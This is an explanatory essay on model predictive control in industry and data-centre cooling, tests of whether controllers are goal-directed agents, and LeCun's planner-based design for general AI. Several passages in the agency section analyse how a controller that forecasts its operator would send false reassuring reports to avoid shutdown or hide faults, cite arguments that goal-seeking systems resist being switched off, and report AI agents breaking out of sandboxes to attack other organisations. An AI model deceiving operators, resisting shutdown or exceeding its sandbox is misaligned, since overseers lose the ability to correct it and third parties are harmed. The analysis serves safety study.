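By 2015 the tools had improved, and commercial software could test a plant, fit new models and load them into a running controller. Engineers still had a lot of work to do before a new model was ready to load. Forbes and colleagues wanted engineers to examine the important models closely and work out which changes in the plant had caused the models to change. They thought this was practical because most chemical processes change slowly enough.

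At Saudi Aramco, staff at each site check every day or week whether the controllers are on and whether their inputs are stuck at a limit, and specialists assess the models every month or quarter. The record of industrial MPC therefore comes from regularly maintained controllers, whose models mostly changed only when an engineer approved the change.

### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

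Data centres provide better experiments, because researchers there have published comparisons between MPC and the controllers it replaced. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an MPC controller for the server floor of a large Google data centre. Dozens of air-handling units cool air over pipes of chilled water and blow it into the aisles between the servers. The controller sets each unit's fan speed and water valve. Its objective is to hold the temperature of the cold aisles and the pressure difference between hot and cold aisles at their targets while using little power and water.

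Each unit previously had its own PID controller, which engineers had tuned by hand. Because these controllers worked independently, some units could run at full capacity while others did almost nothing. The new controller chose the settings for all the units together.

The data center controller used a linear model that at first predicted no change. The software varied every fan and valve at random for three hours to learn their effects, whereas setting up the controls for a new server floor had typically taken weeks. During those three hours, it kept settings within the range that past operation had shown to be safe and limited how far each could move in one step. MPC then took over and solved the optimization problem again every 30 seconds.

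The researchers also trained the same kind of model on two other sets of data and ran each version for about a day. The table compares the cost of power and water, in arbitrary units, at times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets:

| Training data | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| 1 week of records from the PID controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of a controller acting on its own latest model | 140.4 |

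The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the exploration but produced a worse controller. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. The researchers suspect that the model learned this relationship instead of the effects of the fans and valves, the same problem as with the furnace operator's records. The evidence is only suggestive, because each test lasted just a day. Before the researchers restricted the data to comparable times, the first two costs were almost equal, at 115.9 and 116.6.

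They then compared a day of MPC with a week of the old PID control, using the same targets for both:

| Water temperature | Server load | PID cost | MPC cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| High | Low | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| Low | High | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| High | High | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All conditions | All conditions | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

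MPC did best when the cooling system had to work hard, and did worse than the old controllers when it didn't. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports an overall cost reduction of 17.9 percent, but it calculates cost using the quadratic formula from the controller's own objective, which overstates the saving on electricity and water. In dollars, the saving was 6 percent with the old targets and 9.3 percent when MPC controlled cold-aisle temperature directly. Part of the potential saving comes from running the floor slightly warmer, much as refineries profit from running closer to their limits.

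The controller could not move a fan or valve outside its range, but temperature and pressure had no such limits, only penalties for missing their targets. The PID controllers kept closer to the temperature target. Lazic and colleagues also say that a controller in long-term use may need further exploration to cope with rare conditions and gradual changes, but they did not test this.

### Google's autonomous cooling system

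Another Google system worked on the plant that supplies the chilled water. It began in 2016 by making recommendations. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that managers decided whether to follow these recommendations, which cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent. Operators learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much work, so Google let the system carry them out itself.

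*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to forecast how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It selects the combination with the lowest forecast energy use among those that satisfy the safety constraints. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*, the networks also forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that changes would not take the data centre outside its operating limits.

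Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI system estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discards the low-confidence ones. It checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. If the AI system breaks a safety constraint, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. The operators can also take over at any time and return the plant to its old rules. Google deliberately restricted the system to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for reliability.

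At launch, the system used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than the plants had used before. Nine months later, the improvement was about 30 percent. It learned, for example, to save energy in winter by making the water colder than usual. Google attributes the improvement to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But the comparison is with past performance rather than a parallel test, so changes in the plants or the weather may explain part of the improvement.

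These are a company's figures for its own product. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* mentions criticism that the earlier 40 percent claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls that claim the industry's best-known benchmark but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) says that researchers rarely connect forecast accuracy to energy savings.

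Researchers disagree about what to call Google's system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may be predictive control instead. Either way, it combines a predictor with an optimizer.

### Tests in two commercial buildings

The best test of this design took place outside Google. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), researchers from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane adapted it to cool a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their system, BCOOLER, controls chillers, the large machines that cool water for air conditioning. It sets 12 quantities, including whether some equipment is on or off.

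Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy 59 constraints on the settings. Several neural networks then forecast each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements that must stay within limits. Write E for the average forecast of energy use and σ for how much the networks disagree about it. For one of the measurements, write c and s for the corresponding average and disagreement. BCOOLER then applies two rules:

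```
keep an action only if     c + α·s ≤ limit
choose the action with the lowest     E + α·σ
```

Like MOPO, BCOOLER penalizes disagreement, and α sets how cautious it is. Occasionally it explores, favouring actions with a low value of E − α·σ. For example, if α is 1, one action might have a forecast of 100 units of energy and a disagreement of 2, and another a forecast of 98 and a disagreement of 6. BCOOLER normally chooses the first. When it explores, the scores are 98 and 92, so it will probably choose the second and learn more about its effects. It considers only actions that pass the constraints, even when exploring.

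The test lasted three months at each site. BCOOLER and Trane's existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the other building. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so BCOOLER might save more in an average building. BCOOLER kept the measurements within their limits about as often as the existing controller.

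BCOOLER needed many fixes to get this far. The old controller had always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so its records contained little variation in the settings. Models trained on these records often made accurate forecasts without using the settings at all. The researchers had to alter each setting and check whether the forecasts changed as cooling experts expected. They also came to prefer data from BCOOLER's own operation, which covered a wider range of settings.

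The constraints also caused trouble. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but could not list all of them in advance. Some combinations of constraints left BCOOLER with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The researchers and Trane had to work out which limits were necessary. They also found it very hard to choose penalties for soft constraints, and they knew that a forecast could not guarantee that a hard constraint would be met.

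The plant kept changing. Dirt slowly reduced the chillers' efficiency, and cleaning restored it at once. Temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when somebody recalibrated them. BCOOLER retrained its networks every day, but a day supplied only about 300 new examples, so it needed time to adapt to such a jump.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence for BCOOLER as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. BCOOLER was in control for at most about 90 days across the two sites. Even if no serious failures had occurred, a test of this length could not rule out a rate of one a month at 95 percent confidence.

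### The designs side by side

| | Process plant | Google server floor | Google cooling plant | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Set points and valves, up to 283 inputs | Fan speeds and water valves | Settings of cooling equipment | 12 settings, including on/off switches |
| Horizon | Usually until the plant settles, often 1–2 hours | Probably a few minutes | 1 hour for temperature and pressure | Fixed in advance, different for energy and for limits |
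| Constraints | Hard on inputs, mostly soft on outputs | Hard on settings, penalties for missed targets | Operators' safety limits, minimum confidence | 59 on settings, 24 on forecasts |
| Safeguards outside the optimizer | PID loops, alarms, independent safety system | None described | Local checks, automatic switch to a neutral state, older rules as a backup | Building system checks and can change each action |
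| People | Operators can switch it off, engineers maintain the model | Engineers choose targets and safe ranges | Operators set limits and can take over | Managers and engineers write and revise the limits |

The horizon for the server floor is an estimate, because Lazic and colleagues don't state it. They say that the optimizer chose about 1,200 values at a time. With two settings for each of several dozen units, that is roughly 6 to 17 steps of 30 seconds.

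In all four designs, people chose a fixed list of equipment settings before the controller started, and the results appeared on instruments within minutes or hours. The controllers could also correct most of their mistakes, for example by cooling a room that was too warm. Some mistakes, such as making a product purer than necessary, only cost money.

Insulin pumps are a harder case because they cannot remove insulin once they have delivered it. Some use MPC to adjust the dose every few minutes, based on readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. A pump can make up for too small a dose by delivering more, but after too large a dose it can only stop delivery, while the excess insulin keeps lowering the wearer's blood sugar for hours. The pump therefore has to track insulin that is still acting, and it needs a limit on automatic doses that holds even when the forecast is wrong.

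### How much of the record belongs to the controller

Because these systems combined several safeguards, their results don't show how much each one contributed. Luo and colleagues say they wanted to know which of their repairs had mattered, but comparing versions of the system would have taken far longer than three months. The refineries' record has the same limitation.

A perfect safety record could depend heavily on the outer layers. If 4,600 controllers had each run for ten years without causing a disaster, those 46,000 years of operation would be enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that disasters happen less than once in about 15,000 years per controller. But in the earlier example, the operator fails one time in ten and the safety system one time in a thousand, so if they fail independently, only one dangerous move in 10,000 gets past both. The perfect record would therefore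 be compatible with a controller that makes a dangerous move as often as once every 18 months, each of which would cause a disaster without the operator and the safety system.

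## Whether the controller counts as a goal-directed agent

An MPC controller searches for the actions that best serve an objective, which comes close to many definitions of an agent. AI safety researchers worry about agents because a system that pursues a goal may also pursue whatever helps it reach that goal, including its own continued operation. Yet refinery operators can switch their controllers off whenever they like. The main tests of agency suggest that this is because agency alone doesn't make a system resist shutdown, not because the controller isn't an agent.

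### Describing the controller by its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from what it is made of and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. In his view, we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

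*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. A goal doesn't help describe a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the descriptions "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well is much easier to describe by its goal, even if it only reacts to the board and never searches ahead.

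With an unlimited heater, the tank's controller is as borderline a case of an agent as the thermostat, because the formula "heat = 61 − temperature" describes all of its behaviour. Limits on the heater split the formula into as many as 27 pieces, because each of the three settings in a plan can be at its minimum, at its maximum or in between. For five inputs over ten steps, the upper bound is more than 10^23 pieces, though many of the combinations would never occur. The description "minimize this cost within these limits" stays the same length, so the intentional stance is useful for a large controller. It is also unusually literal, since the model serves as the controller's beliefs and the cost function as its desires, and an engineer can read both.

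Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by its responses to inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, they compute

```
P(agent) = likelihood of the behaviour under agents
           ÷ (likelihood under agents + likelihood under devices)
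```

Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on in five cold time steps and off in five warm ones, and the possible goals are to stay near the target, get as hot as possible or get as cold as possible. The formulas give this behavior a likelihood of 1/36 if the thermostat is a device and about 1/33 if it is an agent, so the probability that it is an agent is 52 percent. Now suppose a controller with four heater settings meets 20 different situations three times each and always picks the best setting. A device description has to fit 20 separate responses, so its likelihood falls to about 1 in 10^26. The agent description still has a likelihood of about 1/183, so the probability that the controller is an agent is almost 1.

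The result depends on which devices the observer considers. If they include a short formula that fits all 20 responses, the device description is again competitive with the agent description. The method is also based only on a system's behavior, which can achieve a result by accident, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe.

### Changing what its actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

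If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will turn on the cooler when the room is cold, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by trial and error generally fails the test once training has ended, but the training process passes.

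An MPC controller passes the test of adapting when its actions have different effects, as long as its model reflects the change. With the model y = 2u and a target of 60, it sets the input to 30. If an engineer changes the gain in the model to 3, the controller sets the input to 20. If the tank's heater is replaced with a cooler and the model has the right sign for its effect, the controller leaves the cooler off at 55 degrees and runs it at full power at 65. Nobody has to write a new control rule, because the optimizer recalculates the action at every step.

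The controller can also reach the same target in a different way if a valve fails. Suppose a furnace has two fuel valves. Opening the first by 1 percent raises the temperature by 2 degrees, and opening the second by 1 percent raises it by 1 degree. To raise the temperature by 6 degrees with the smallest sum of squared moves, the controller opens the first valve by 2.4 percent and the second by 1.2 percent. If the first valve jams and its status signal reports the fault, the controller opens the second by 6 percent instead. Qin and Badgwell say that plants commonly have more inputs than outputs, so a controller often has another way to reach its target.

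The test's result can depend on how the controller is built and whether the engineers who update it count as part of the system. If the plant changes and the model doesn't, the controller keeps applying the old model, and if that model now has the sign of an effect wrong, the controller's errors grow. The system that adapts is then the controller together with its engineers. BCOOLER did more of the adapting itself, because it retrained its networks every day. The original version of Cutler's algorithm for Shell ignored limits, so engineers could do most of the calculation in advance and store only the numbers that gave the first move. Such a controller makes the same moves as one that solves the problem afresh each time, but it fails the test on its own because a change to the model has no effect until someone repeats the calculation.

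### Scoring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

```
score = average log-probability of its choices, assuming the goal
      − average log-probability of its choices, assuming random choice
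```

The first line allows for imperfect competence and uses whichever level of competence best fits the behaviour. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A controller that always picks the best of four heater settings scores 1.39 per decision, the highest possible score with four options. But a thermostat that always makes the better of two choices also gets the highest score possible with two options, 0.69. The score measures how well the behaviour fits a goal, and little can be inferred from it about how the system produced that behaviour.

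MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal its actions cannot affect. A controller can affect whether it stays on, even though none of its inputs is connected to its switch, because operators sometimes switch off a controller that behaves oddly. Holding the temperature steady tends to keep the operators content, so the controller's behaviour may fit the goal "stay on" fairly well.

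The adaptation test can separate the goal of controlling temperature from the goal of staying in operation. If the operators start switching off any controller that changes the heater by more than 1 degree per step, the controller will keep making the same moves because its model has not changed. It therefore passes the test for temperature but fails it for its own operation.

Some researchers set a higher bar for agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that a thermostat only reacts and has no internal way to evaluate alternatives. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends a deliberative notion of agency, while allowing that other fields may need other notions. An MPC controller comes closer than a thermostat to meeting both standards because it compares plans before it acts. *When Intelligence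 Becomes Agency* (2026) also objects that a thermostat does not control when it decides, and most MPC controllers share that limitation because they run on a fixed schedule. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties agency to norms that come from a system's own continued existence. An MPC controller clearly fails this standard because its targets come from engineers and the site's economic optimizer.

### When an operator takes an input away

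If an operator takes over one of the furnace's valves, the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed treat that valve as a measured disturbance. Suppose the controller must raise the temperature by 6 degrees and the operator opens the first valve by 1 percent. The controller adds the resulting 2 degrees to its forecast and opens the second valve by 4 percent to supply the other 4 degrees. Its plan includes no step to regain control of the first valve.

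The controller does, however, counteract the effect of the operator's action. If the operator closes the first valve by 1 percent to cool the furnace by 2 degrees, the controller opens the second by 2 percent and cancels the cooling. An operator who wants a cooler furnace has to change the target or switch the controller off. Although the controller counteracts anything that moves the temperature away from its target, it does nothing to prevent losing control of the temperature.

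The response to failed sensors shows the same thing, since DMC-plus and RMPCT stop controlling the plant when they lose a critical measurement. Designers generally prefer a controller to keep running where it safely can. The last objective on Qin and Badgwell's list is to control as much of the plant as possible when signals and equipment fail.

The optimizer doesn't pursue that objective, although the objective looks a little like self-preservation. At each step, the software reads the measurements and their status, applies fixed rules to decide which inputs and outputs to use, and only then optimizes, so the optimizer never compares staying on with switching off. In one simulation of a catalytic cracker, an oxygen analyser fails and leaves two temperatures that respond almost identically to the inputs. The software keeps controlling the flue-gas temperature, which engineers ranked higher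 in advance, and stops controlling the other.

The controller's cost function has terms for outputs, inputs, changes in inputs and constraint violations, but none for whether the controller is running. Every forecast also assumes that the controller will carry out the whole plan. Since no forecast includes a shutdown, no plan can score better by preventing one.

### If the predictor also forecast the operator

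A general predictor might forecast the operator's decisions along with the temperature. Suppose the tank is at 60 degrees, the horizon is three steps, and an operator is about to decide whether to switch the controller off. If she switches it off, the heater stops and the tank cools to 59, 58 and 57, for a total penalty of 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. If she leaves it on, the controller holds the tank at 60 and the penalty is zero.

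Suppose also that the controller can send her a message. The predicted chance of a shutdown is 50 percent without a message and 10 percent after a reassuring report. The cost function still includes only temperature, but the expected cost is 7 without the report and 1.4 with it, so the optimizer sends the report whether or not it is true.

Stephen Omohundro, whom Kenton and colleagues cite, argued in 2008 that very different goals would lead AI systems to preserve themselves. MacDermott and colleagues put the underlying point more generally. An agent that optimizes one variable has an incentive to control any variable that lies between its decision and that goal. Here, the operator's choice lies between the message and the temperature. The optimizer favours the message when

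```
reduction in the chance of shutdown × extra cost of a shutdown
      >  cost of sending the message
```

The result changes if any part of this is missing:

| Change to the example | Expected cost without message | Expected cost with message | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1.4 | Send it |
| The message doesn't affect the operator | 7 | 7 | No preference |
| The operator decides after the horizon ends | 0 | 0 | No preference |
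| A backup controller holds the tank at 60 | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| The backup holds it at 59.9 | 0.015 | 0.003 | Send it |
| The same backup, and a message costs 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.023 | Don't send it |

The first condition is that the controller can take an action that influences the operator. Its ordinary moves may be enough, even without a message channel. If the predictor learned that operators distrust sudden moves, the optimizer would favour plans that look reasonable. Such plans might make the controller easier to work with, but the same search could also favour plans that hide a fault.

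Even when the controller can't prevent a forecast shutdown, it can change its plan to offset part of the effect in advance. If the operator is certain to switch it off after one step, the best plan is to add 2 degrees of heat instead of the usual 1. The tank then goes to 61, 60 and 59 degrees, for a total penalty of 2. Adding 1 degree would take it to 60, 59 and 58, for a penalty of 5.

The second condition is a horizon long enough to include the consequences of a shutdown, although a terminal cost that rewards staying in control would have the same effect. The third is that a shutdown leads to a worse result on the controller's objective. In a refinery the PID loops take over, so the loss is small, but even a small loss affects what an optimizer chooses unless influencing people carries a larger penalty. If the backup did better than the controller on that objective, the same search would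 favour messages that encouraged the operator to switch the controller off, so the argument doesn't predict a general drive to survive.

Designers could try to remove the incentive by scoring every plan as if nobody would intervene, which is what MPC does now. That may be hard with a learned predictor. Kenton and colleagues examine a similar proposal for recommender systems, which may push users towards extreme views because the clicks of users with such views are easier to predict. The system would score recommendations by the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of by actual clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

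Kenton and colleagues show that whether a recommender system influences opinions in a goal-directed way depends on how its designers built the user model. If they fitted it to past clicks, the data already reflect how recommendations changed people's views. A change in how people react to content would then change the predicted clicks, and so the recommendations. By the adaptation test, the system may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its score doesn't include them. Similarly, if a controller's model is fitted to records of operators at work, the operators' reactions could affect the controller's score.

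### Degrees, descriptions and labels

Other researchers doubt that there is a single answer to whether a system is an agent. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished weak and strong notions of agency in 1995, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) credits them with first discussing agency in AI as a spectrum. Even the weak notion includes autonomy, timely responses, initiative towards a goal, and interaction with other agents, and an ordinary MPC controller lacks the last of these.

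Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that an observer has to make four choices before judging whether a system is an agent: where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. If any goal counts as meaningful, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. For an MPC controller, the boundary could enclose only the optimizer, or also the model and the engineers who update it. An observer could call the controller adaptive because its moves change with the temperature, or non-adaptive because the same measurements, targets and model always produce the same move.

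Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They also point out that the usual models assume a single agent. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An operator and a system that forecasts her behaviour form a similar pair. If she learns that the system chooses its reports to reassure her, she may stop believing them, and the forecast of a 10 percent chance of shutdown will then be wrong.

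The critics are right that the verdict depends on the observer's choices, and the people who devised the tests largely agree. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that acts predictably can score perfectly on the "goal" of taking the actions it takes. But once an observer has chosen a variable, such as whether the controller is running, the test has a definite result, because a change in how operators react either alters the controller's plans or doesn't. Agreeing to call the controller a device also wouldn't change the calculation with the reassuring report.

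Whether a controller counts as an agent matters more when rules depend on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that rates how intentional an AI system's behaviour is and uses the levels as thresholds for managing risk. The bottom level for purpose covers systems that only react and have no representation of a goal. A furnace controller has an explicit goal, so it would presumably rank above a reactive network that talks to thousands of people, even though the network could do more harm. Some researchers want developers to build AI systems that are explicitly not agents. A system that only makes forecasts might qualify, but adding an optimizer that acts on those forecasts could make it an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test.

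Asking whether a system's plans depend on how its operators will react is more useful than asking whether it counts as an agent. An engineer can check this for a refinery controller by reading its list of variables, but a learned predictor has no such list, and its behaviour can be hard to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. When they added a key that served no purpose, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model was pursuing the key or was confused by it.

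They therefore trained small networks to read the model's internal activations, and recovered a rough map that included the model's own position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The researchers knew what to look for, and their main test grids were at most 15 squares wide, with four possible moves. They say there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. In a general predictor, information about the operator could take many forms, and the plans might use it even if researchers failed to find it.

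## The proposal to build general AI as a predictive controller

Yann LeCun's design for general AI borrows openly from MPC. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He expects a system built like a controller to be safer than a language model, because people would write its objectives directly. Researchers have built robots that plan this way, but without the guardrails he relies on for safety.

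### A world model, a task and guardrails

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, describes the main parts. A perception module turns sensor data into a representation, a list of numbers that describes the present state of the world. A world model forecasts how the representation will change under a sequence of actions. A task objective measures how far the forecast ends from the goal, and guardrail objectives add a cost for dangerous states. The guardrails are immutable, so neither training nor the task can alter them. The system then searches for the actions with the lowest total:

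```
minimize    C(s(T)) + G(s(1)) + G(s(2)) + … + G(s(T))
where       s(t+1) = model( s(t), a(t) )
```

Here s is the represented state, a is the action, C is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost. In his slides, he calls this scheme "identical to Model Predictive Control (MPC)".

Suppose a robot is carrying hot coffee to a table, and C is the distance left in metres. The direct route reaches the table, so C is 0, but it passes over somebody's laptop, so the guardrail cost G is 100. A detour ends half a metre short, so C is 0.5 and G is 0, and the robot takes the detour. The slides treat guardrails as costs, which makes them soft constraints, so a large enough gain on the task could outweigh them.

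LeCun would stack several such planners. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level minimizes the distance to Paris, and its plan starts with going to the airport. The distance to the airport becomes the objective of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. Higher levels forecast further ahead in less detail, and every level has its own guardrails. When the future is uncertain, the model would forecast several outcomes, and the planner could prepare for the average or the worst of them.

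### Why he expects it to be controllable

LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely by training it on examples of good answers. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he objects that these examples can't cover every question, because people can ask an unlimited number. A planner with a good world model could handle a new situation because it would work out what to do from the objective. The heated tank's controller does this on a small scale, since it needs no examples of tanks at 65 degrees when an engineer raises the target from 60 to 65.

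His 2024 slides also give a mathematical argument against language models. If each word has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1 percent, this probability is 37 percent for 100 words and 0.7 percent for 500. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that later words can't repair them, so it doesn't apply to a model that checks and corrects its work. The argument also isn't specific to language models, since a planner's forecast errors compound too. MPC reduces this problem by measuring again.

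Robot experiments give some support to the argument about examples. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares a planner with π0.5, a model that learned to turn written instructions into robot movements. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 53 percent of attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, but in none of the attempts to lift one. The researchers suspect that its training data rarely included the word "lift". The planner, which received a picture of the desired result instead of an instruction, succeeded in 27 percent of the pick-and-place attempts and 50 percent of the lifting attempts. The researchers caution that this is not a direct comparison, because the two systems differed in training as well as in how they received their goals.

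### What the planners can do

These planners use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's design for the world model. A JEPA forecasts the representation of a future image instead of the image itself, so it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder, the network that produces the representation, on more than a million hours of video. They then trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The planner receives a goal image and searches for the action whose forecast is closest to that image. It plans only one step ahead, carries out the action, takes a new picture and plans again. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute. The researchers limited each move to about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few larger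 ones, much as a refinery engineer keeps a valve within its tested range.

In one test, the forecast cost was lowest for a move about half as long as the correct one. Replanning can make up for an error like that, and in three reaching tests the arm got within 4 centimetres of its goal.

RoboJEPA is a larger successor, with 8 billion parameters and 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot. The table shows success rates on real arms:

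| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | RoboJEPA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | Not reported |
| Grasp an object | Cup 65%, box 25% | 67% |
| Lift an object | Not reported | 50% |
| Pick up and place | Cup 80%, box 65%, with two intermediate goal images | 27%, with only the final image |

The tests used different objects and setups, but the last row suggests that the intermediate images matter a lot. For V-JEPA 2-AC, people had divided the job into grasping, moving and placing, so a one-step planner could do each part by moving closer to the next picture. RoboJEPA had to find the intermediate steps itself. The samples are also small, with 20 trials behind each V-JEPA 2-AC figure, so the true success rate for the 80 percent result could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent.

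In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller model, with 15 million parameters, that finishes a plan in under a second. It forecasts five steps, which cover 25 simulator steps, and its test goals were also 25 steps away. They list short horizons and dependence on well-chosen training data among its limitations. *LeWAM* (2026) reports that earlier JEPA planners succeeded only 10.9 percent of the time when the goal was 100 steps away, compared with 46.2 percent for its own method.

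Progress has been fast. *D-JEPA* (2026) kept the V-JEPA 2-AC planner but changed the model to rank actions better, raising success on two physical tasks from 64 to 81 percent. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), whose model represents a scene as separate objects, reports 86.1 percent success on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 percent for a successor of the original V-JEPA 2. *WA-JEPA* (2026) reaches 97 percent on a standard set of robot manipulation tasks.

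Some of these gains come from moving away from pure planning. In *WA-JEPA* and *LeWAM*, a network trained on recorded actions proposes actions, and the world model helps improve the proposals or choose among them. This may make the system exploit model errors less, but its behaviour again depends partly on examples, which LeCun wanted to avoid.

None of the three planners described in detail above has a guardrail objective. V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA all minimize a single quantity, the distance between the forecast and the goal image. The objective scores two plans equally if they lead to the same final image, even if only one of them moves the arm around a person. The limit of 13 centimetres per move restricts the actions and would work equally well without a world model. The success rates are therefore evidence that the planning works, but not that guardrails would.

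LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to develop the approach commercially. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that the company had no product or research result of its own at the time. Observer reported in June that the company's intended markets include robotics, health care and industrial process control, where MPC began. Much of MPC's safety record could apply to a system that controlled a furnace through a fixed set of inputs and had a separate shutdown system. LeCun's larger aim is human-level AI, which he told a technology conference would not arrive next year.

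### Objectives and sandboxes

In October 2026, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’, Fortune reports*). The incidents included the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked, but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

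Process engineers would agree with part of this, since they too rely on protection outside the controller. The agents ran on language models, so the incidents are not evidence against LeCun's own design.

But his diagnosis makes it harder to rely on objectives for safety. If the agents did what people asked and still attacked another company, then the people had left something out of the request. Guardrail objectives would have stopped the attack only if somebody had thought to penalize that kind of action and the world model had identified it in the forecast. A good sandbox can block an attack without meeting either condition. If LeCun's systems also needed good sandboxes, their safety would depend partly on the same protection that failed in July.

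### The missing cost function

LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a fixed module called the intrinsic cost. The planner tries to keep this cost low over time, so the module determines the goals the system pursues. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, argues that LeCun has left the hardest part of the problem unsolved because nobody knows what to put in this module.

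The paper's suggestions include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity. Byrnes points out that a system with any of these has a reason to resist being switched off. Leaving them out wouldn't solve the problem, because an ordinary aim such as designing a better solar cell gives a system the same reason. The tank's controller with a message channel is a simple example of this, since its only aim was a steady temperature.

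Other terms in the cost function would therefore have to make the system care about people, and the paper covers these in a few phrases. Byrnes tries to fill in the details. Developers might ask people to rate video clips by how well the humans in them are doing, train a network to reproduce the ratings, and then freeze it. The planner would look for actions that the frozen network rates highly. If people on a permanent supply of drugs smiled and thanked the machine, the network might rate that very highly.

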